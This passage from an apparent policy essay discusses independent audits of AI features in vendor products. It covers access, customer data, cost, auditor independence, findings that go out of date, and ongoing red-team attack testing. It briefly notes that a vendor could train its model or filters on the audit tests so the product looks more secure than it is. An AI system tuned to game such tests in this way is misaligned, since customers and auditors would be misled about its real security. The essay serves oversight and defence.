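Vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a competitor could copy a system prompt and an attacker could study a filter to get around it. But auditors can examine this material without taking it away, by reading code in a secure room at the vendor's offices or running tests through an interface that doesn't expose the underlying files. Confidentiality agreements discourage auditors from leaking what they learn, as they do employees. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the bigger risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. A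 model that belongs to another company is a harder problem, because the vendor can't grant auditors access to it.

An examination of a shared service could also expose other customers' data. In the Exchange Online case, the law and Microsoft's contracts limited what the company could tell the government about victims without their consent. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by attacking only test accounts. To search real logs, they could adapt a method that Casper and colleagues describe for testing models. In that method, auditors develop a test on mock data and the company runs it on the real system. For logs, the auditor would write the search using invented records, and the vendor would run it and return only totals. Because the vendor could alter the search or its results, the auditor should first plant records in test accounts and check that the totals include them.

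A file describing unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals. The vendor already holds such a file, so an audit adds risk mainly if someone makes another copy. An auditing firm that stored details of flaws in ten vendors' products would be an attractive target. It would be safer if each vendor kept its own details and the firm kept only its conclusions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence, which would reveal any later change to that evidence.

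Cost is a serious obstacle for small vendors. A $300,000 audit costs $100 per customer for a vendor with 3,000 customers, but $10,000 per customer for a vendor with 30. Brundage and colleagues based their estimates on much larger companies, and a narrow audit of one repair should cost less. Even so, a small vendor might protect its customers better by spending the money on a repair that closes a whole class of routes. An outside audit makes most sense when many customers use the same feature or the data is especially sensitive.

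An auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to please it. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the auditor may still want to be hired next year. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about auditors who depend heavily on a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, limit how much of their income comes from one client, and be paid in ways that don't rely on the company being audited. For an embedded AI feature, a group of customers could choose the auditor and the vendor could pay into a common fund.

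Public funding also has problems. Vendors didn't pay the Cyber Safety Review Board, but a new administration could dismiss its members in a day, and some members came from private companies. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained in 2025 that nothing held the board accountable for preventing conflicts of interest.

Findings also go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate one may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes. An attack success rate may lapse with the next model, but a finding that ordinary code deletes unapproved web addresses holds until someone changes that code or the approved list. Findings about the past can last much longer. For example, a new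 model in Copilot wouldn't change a finding that the vendor's search for EchoLeak attacks would have detected most thefts.

### Partial remedies

Customers could get much of the benefit without a full audit, for example from a confidential review with a public summary. The auditor would give the vendor a detailed report and publish a summary of what they examined, what the vendor excluded, how much access they had and what they concluded. The vendor should be able to correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove dangerous details, but not rewrite the conclusions. If the vendor refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should say so in the summary. Otherwise a vendor could withhold its network records and still advertise a review that "found no evidence of exploitation".

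Repeated testing can partly address the problem of audit results going out of date. An outside firm could keep an account on the live product and run a set of attacks every week and after each announced change. It would repeat old attacks to check whether repaired flaws had returned, and add new ones to check whether the defences worked only against the old set. The vendor should agree not to train its model or filters on the tests, because that would make the product look more secure than it is. Such testing is fairly cheap and needs no source code, but it can't establish whether anyone used a flaw in the past.

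Large customers can also negotiate rights before they sign a contract, since the Commerce Department's experience shows that asking for logs after an attack may be too late. The contract could let the customer commission a review after any flaw that could have exposed its data, and require the vendor to keep records of outgoing requests for at least a year. It should also allow the vendor to share the review's summary with smaller customers, who have less power to demand a review.
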